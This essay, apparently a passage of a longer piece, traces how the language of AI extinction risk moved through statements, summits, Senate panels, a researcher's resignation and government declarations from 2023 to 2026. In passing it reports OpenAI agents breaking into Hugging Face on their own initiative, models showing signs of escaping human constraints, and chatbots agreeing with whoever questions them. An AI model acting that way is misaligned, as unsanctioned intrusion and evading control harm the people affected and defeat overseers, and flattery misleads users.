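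On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. In a preamble, the center explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a short text might help, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported. More than 350 people signed the statement, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter.

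| | Pause letter | Critics' reply | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | "loss of control of our civilization" | Exploitation, synthetic media, concentrated power | "extinction from AI" |
| Stop training the largest models? | Yes, for six months | No | No |
| Identify synthetic media? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hold developers responsible for harm? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disclose training data? | No | Yes | No |
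| Signed by the heads of the leading laboratories? | No | No | Yes |

Of the three texts, the statement used the most frightening word and made the fewest demands. The executives probably found it easier to sign because they could call preventing extinction a global priority without promising to do anything differently.

Critics immediately suspected a commercial motive. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cited a March column in which Brian Merchant argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing strategy. Technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out that nobody knew who funded the Center for AI Safety, and suggested a link with executives asking for regulation. Social media companies had previously called for regulation in order to have a say when lawmakers wrote the rules.

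In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks that governments should deal with alongside extinction. But the signatories had signed only the one-sentence statement, and that was what reporters quoted. The Los Angeles Times, DW and the New York Times all put "risk of extinction" in their headlines. These headlines are the clearest effect of the statement's wording in 2023, because the phrase came from the statement and does not appear in the pause letter.

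### Bletchley Park and the Senate

The British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Just before it began, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a missed opportunity. They objected to a closed event dominated by big technology companies, and said the organisers had marginalised the people AI affected most, such as workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers judged by their postcode.

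Critics had reason to complain about the Bletchley summit's agenda, since most of the roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The Bletchley Declaration was less one-sided. In it, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. They also said governments needed to address bias and privacy.

Britain used the occasion to launch an AI Safety Institute to test new models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. Ministers justified the change by citing national security and the fight against crime. The change does not prove that existential risk had pushed discrimination aside, because the new priorities included the present harms of fraud and child sexual abuse, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

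A month after the Bletchley summit, Chuck Schumer asked everyone at a US Senate forum for their p(doom). Hanna has since recalled this as the ninth of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, but the ninth, on national security, took place later the same day.

The guests came from varied organizations. A list that Axios (2023) published the day before included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades; Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation; and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. PYMNTS's *Senate Grapples With AI’s Existential Threats Amid Industry’s Dueling Narratives* (2023) also lists Aleksander Madry of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic.

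Nobody has published a list of who answered Schumer's question or what they said. The session was closed, and the people who described it to Axios gave neither names nor figures. According to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*, Schumer told reporters afterwards that the panellists had been calmer than the public warnings, and that some of those he had expected to be most worried were not.

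The participants' written statements are public, and one came from a sceptic, Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at a technology think tank. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) called claims that AI developers were playing God misleading, but also included a section on how policymakers should contend with existential risks. Omaar thought the fears exaggerated but could still advise the Senate on them.

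Bender and Hanna treat the forum as a sign of how much attention the Senate gave to extinction, but it was one of nine sessions. The others covered subjects such as the workforce, elections, privacy and copyright, according to *{Resource} AI Insight Forum Testimonies*. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer summed up the discussion by saying that AI posed "both immediate and long-term risks". The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which he led, published a roadmap in May 2024 that mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" as part of the background to its work. The group left the writing of laws to the usual committees, and Congress passed no general AI law that year on either kind of risk.

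### "Doomer" as a political label

By 2025 the most powerful people using this vocabulary in Washington rejected the warnings. In Paris that February, at a successor to the Bletchley summit, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. In August David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because no single laboratory had raced ahead to superhuman AI. "Doomer" had described how pessimistic someone was, but it now also implied that their proposals for regulation had no basis.

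It is harder to show that the label defeated any particular rule. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His party's platform had justified this by saying that the order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", which sounds more like an attack on its provisions about bias than on talk of extinction. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, he objected that it covered only the largest models, rather than that the danger was imaginary, and said smaller models might be just as dangerous.

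Hype critics also use the word "doomer". Decca Muldowney, who writes for Bender and Hanna's newsletter, criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for "taking cues from AI Doomers like Hinton" and wants him to listen to workers instead. Muldowney uses the word to argue for regulating AI companies on grounds other than extinction risk, whereas Sacks used it to argue against regulation.

Journalists have added to the confusion. In May 2026 an article in The Hill (reprinted by prorevnews, 2026) called people who fear an existential threat "AI skeptics" and said that some had labelled them "doomers". Bender is a sceptic in almost the opposite sense, because she doubts that the machines they fear will ever exist. Readers could easily have assumed that she and Hinton were on the same side.

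### Bernie Sanders and the runaway train

Sanders, who has spent his career defending workers, mattered to the hype critics because they had expected him to be an ally. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes Bender as probably the person most responsible for the left's view that a language model is just a powerful autocomplete. Sanders, however, took his view of AI from Hinton.

In October 2025, staff on a Senate committee where Sanders leads the Democrats asked ChatGPT about job losses and reported that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. In December, Sanders wrote in the Guardian that a superintelligent AI might replace humans in controlling the planet. Muldowney (2025), in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, supported many of the report's recommendations, including a 32-hour working week, profit-sharing and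 a tax on robots. But the staff had quoted job forecasts from Amodei and Musk and had not spoken to any workers who might lose their jobs. This is a strong objection to the report whether or not superintelligence is possible.

In March 2026 Sanders posted a video interview with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about privacy. The video drew more than two million views. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) pointed out that the chatbot was not revealing any secrets, because chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking. Gebru called privacy a real problem but wrote that "Bernie's job seems to be lobbying for Anthropic".

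The panel that drew the most criticism, "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation", took place at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. Sanders invited two researchers from North America, the physicist Max Tegmark, who is president of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Two more joined by video from China: Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance.

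According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), all four scientists agreed that warnings such as Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction were not overstated. Tegmark thought the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI was "likely to be a lot higher than 20%". The two figures are not directly comparable because collapse and extinction are different events.

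The speakers disagreed on other points, including how superintelligent machines would treat people. Krueger expected them to treat people as people treat animals whose habitats are in the way. Zeng replied that AI mirrors human behaviour, so people who became more compassionate might create a compassionate machine. He also thought current AI could cause a catastrophe because people overestimate how much it understands, a worry that Bender shares. Xue said it was inaccurate to describe the United States and China as being in a race.

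Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", Responsible Statecraft reported. Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists could sit down with each other, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

Bender and Hanna watched recordings of the panel on their podcast with Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher. Her best argument was about the comparison with nuclear weapons, which Sanders had used to call for a treaty. She said everyone who discusses nuclear weapons understands that people decide whether to build and use them, but the panel attributed agency to an imaginary future machine and left out the people who build, sell and profit from it. She is right about nuclear weapons, but treaty negotiators have an extra problem to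 solve with AI because agents can take steps nobody asked for, as OpenAI's did less than three months later when they broke into Hugging Face.

Bender added that nuclear treaties bind governments, whereas an AI treaty would have governments make promises about private companies. This objection is weaker, because such treaties already exist. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires member countries to regulate their chemical companies and let international inspectors visit them.

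Hanna's main complaint was that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour in passing, then spent most of his time on extinction. She also said that policymaking on existential risk takes "all the other oxygen out of the room", and claimed that SB 1047, for example, had prevented laws on discrimination, labour and data transparency. A California bill against discrimination by automated systems did fail in 2024, but Newsom signed another that requires developers to describe their training data. To blame SB 1047 for the failure, Hanna would need evidence that it had taken votes or time away from the discrimination bill.

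The evidence contradicts some of the podcast's claims about the science. Maréchal spoke of an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that the fears were "cuckoo", but in the AI Impacts surveys the median researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Hanna called it "bullshit" when Krueger said that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code, but by the end of 2026 AI was writing most of that code.

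Tegmark and Sanders both said that 95 percent of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. Hanna asked, "What polling?", and she was right to question this number too. It probably comes from a 2025 survey by Tegmark's own institute, in which 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The remaining 95 percent would include anyone who was unsure.

In May, Gebru argued that calling AI a god or a devil helps companies that claim to be building a super brain, according to a summary in Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026).

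### The case for joining the two arguments

Sanders's defenders can answer Maréchal by quoting Sanders, who said that "the richest, most powerful people in the world" were building a runaway train with no brakes. A writer at Common Dreams pointed out that the subject of that sentence is human: "The train has owners; the owners have ...". On this reading, a small class of people already controls the machines and uses them for its own ends, so the catastrophe doesn't depend on a science-fiction scenario.

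The two arguments also share a premise. Krueger told the panel that AI companies want systems that can do everything people can do. If they succeed, employers will need far fewer workers, whether or not anyone loses control of the machines. People who are needed for a job can strike or refuse an order, and replacing them removes that limit on whoever is in charge. Sanders gave a military example in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, asking whether leaders would go to war more readily if they could send robots instead of soldiers. In the next paragraph he asked whether AI threatened human control of the planet. Both questions concern what happens when the powerful no longer depend on other people.

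This is a good argument for discussing labour and extinction together, but the same policies wouldn't necessarily help with both. A 32-hour week would share the gains from automation without making a dangerous model safer. Public ownership would change who profits from a laboratory, but a public laboratory could also lose control of its AI.

Maréchal said that many progressives in Washington want to "make common cause" with x-risk advocates because the same policies would address both dangers. She replied that this is impossible, since one of the dangers is made up. That doesn't follow, because a law that makes companies liable for damage is worth having if it protects people from discrimination, even if some of its supporters back it for a mistaken reason. She raised a more serious worry that effective altruists, many of whom regard extinction as the greatest danger, were putting large sums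 into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Partners with that much money could decide which parts of a shared programme get dropped.

A few weeks before the panel, Maréchal attended a press conference that Sanders held with union leaders. Despite a few "doomer shibboleths" in his opening remarks, she was impressed because the rest was about what automation would do to working people. So even a critic like her could accept an event that combined the two arguments, as long as it focused mainly on labour.

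On 3 September, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He had been saying for months that the danger required such a response, so fear of extinction clearly shaped his own proposal. There is no sign yet that the panel persuaded other senators, and its audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists.

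### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, five days after Sanders announced his bill. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake. He said that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped.

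Evan Hubinger's public agreement made the story harder to dismiss. He still worked at Anthropic, estimated the risk at over 10 percent within a decade, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence with human intentions. Two of his colleagues also supported Coxon's account. Stanciuc called Hubinger "a serving executive", while Philip Ball thought Hubinger and Coxon might be "mere foot soldiers". Hubinger leads a research team, so both descriptions are misleading, each in a way that suits the writer's argument.

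Other people had given similar warnings when they left AI companies, but they reached far fewer readers. The figures come from Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

| Resignation | Words | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
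| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

Lichtenberg at one point describes the views on Coxon's post as "over 100 million accounts", but one account can view a post many times, so fewer people than that saw it. The post still had about 16 times as many views as Leike's and 100 times as many as Sharma's.

Lichtenberg doubts that the argument made the difference and calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but the wording differed. Leike complained about a company's priorities, and Sharma's phrase could refer to almost any danger. Coxon was specific about who might die and when, writing that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The language of extinction may therefore explain some of the reach of Coxon's post, but it can't explain all of it, because Hinton had talked about extinction in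 2023 without causing a comparable reaction.

One of Lichtenberg's explanations is that the public had turned against data centres. Polls first found majorities opposed to them in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think it was good to build them rapidly, and 77 percent were worried about higher electricity rates. If this prepared people to listen to Coxon, a present harm drew attention to extinction, whereas the distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

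The backlash can't be the whole explanation either, because Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and got a hundredth of the attention. By September, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Coxon also had Hubinger's support. Three resignations are too few to work out how much each of these factors mattered.

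Luck may also have contributed. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it to others. Something as trivial as the time of a post can start a cascade. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so Coxon's 100 million views are not evidence that he was right.

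Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg counts Sanders's legislation as part of this response, but Sanders had announced it before Coxon resigned. Cruz's remark is weak evidence of a change in policy, because he had championed a ban on state AI laws a year earlier, and someone can find a technology frightening and still oppose regulating it.

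Hype critics disagreed about how to respond to the story. Marcus defended Coxon's character but told people not to expect extinction by 2030. Richard Seymour called the warnings a sales pitch. Cal Newport took the researchers at their word and argued that the public should be outraged at the researchers' employers.

Ball directed most of his criticism at the press. When Hinton defended Hubinger's estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thought that she and other journalists had learned to treat the makers of a technology as the best judges of what it will do. He quoted Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and argued that critics should challenge the framing of the debate instead of the probabilities.

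Journalists should ask what an estimate is based on, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting the end of the world. But Coxon and Hubinger were also describing the companies they had worked for. Hubinger was one of the best available witnesses on whether Anthropic had a plan for controlling superintelligence.

### What governments now say

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon resigned, President Trump told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", giving the most dramatic term in the debate a new meaning. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. But in official speech, a program that sorts a department's post would now count as super intelligence. To anyone who used the word that way, Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence would sound like a proposal to ban all AI, and a critic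 who says that superintelligence doesn't exist would seem to be denying that chatbots exist.

Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day. Reuters later reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord's name was inflated, but the policy that came with it was fairly ordinary, since audits are one of the few measures that both x-risk advocates and many hype critics support.

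In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham chose the language of control. On 30 November he called on all countries to agree that humans must always remain in charge of AI, and warned that it might soon start to improve itself without human direction. He wants other governments to join a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Human control is a broad enough aim to cover both a benefits officer overruling a faulty program and a laboratory shutting down a dangerous model. But Bender would probably object that AI can't take control from anyone, and that the phrase obscures the fact that companies already have it.

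The most explicit official language came from China. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

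All three governments changed their language within three months of Coxon's resignation, but he may not have caused the change. The July break-in at Hugging Face and the rapid progress of AI gave each government other reasons to change. Documents or interviews showing why officials chose these words would be much better evidence than the dates.

Polls can't show how far the public has come to fear extinction, because pollsters have kept asking about different things. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future, which could mean extinction or mass unemployment. The 2026 poll questions about data centres concerned construction and electricity bills. In October 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, but they might think so because they worry about extinction, their jobs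 or their children's use of chatbots.
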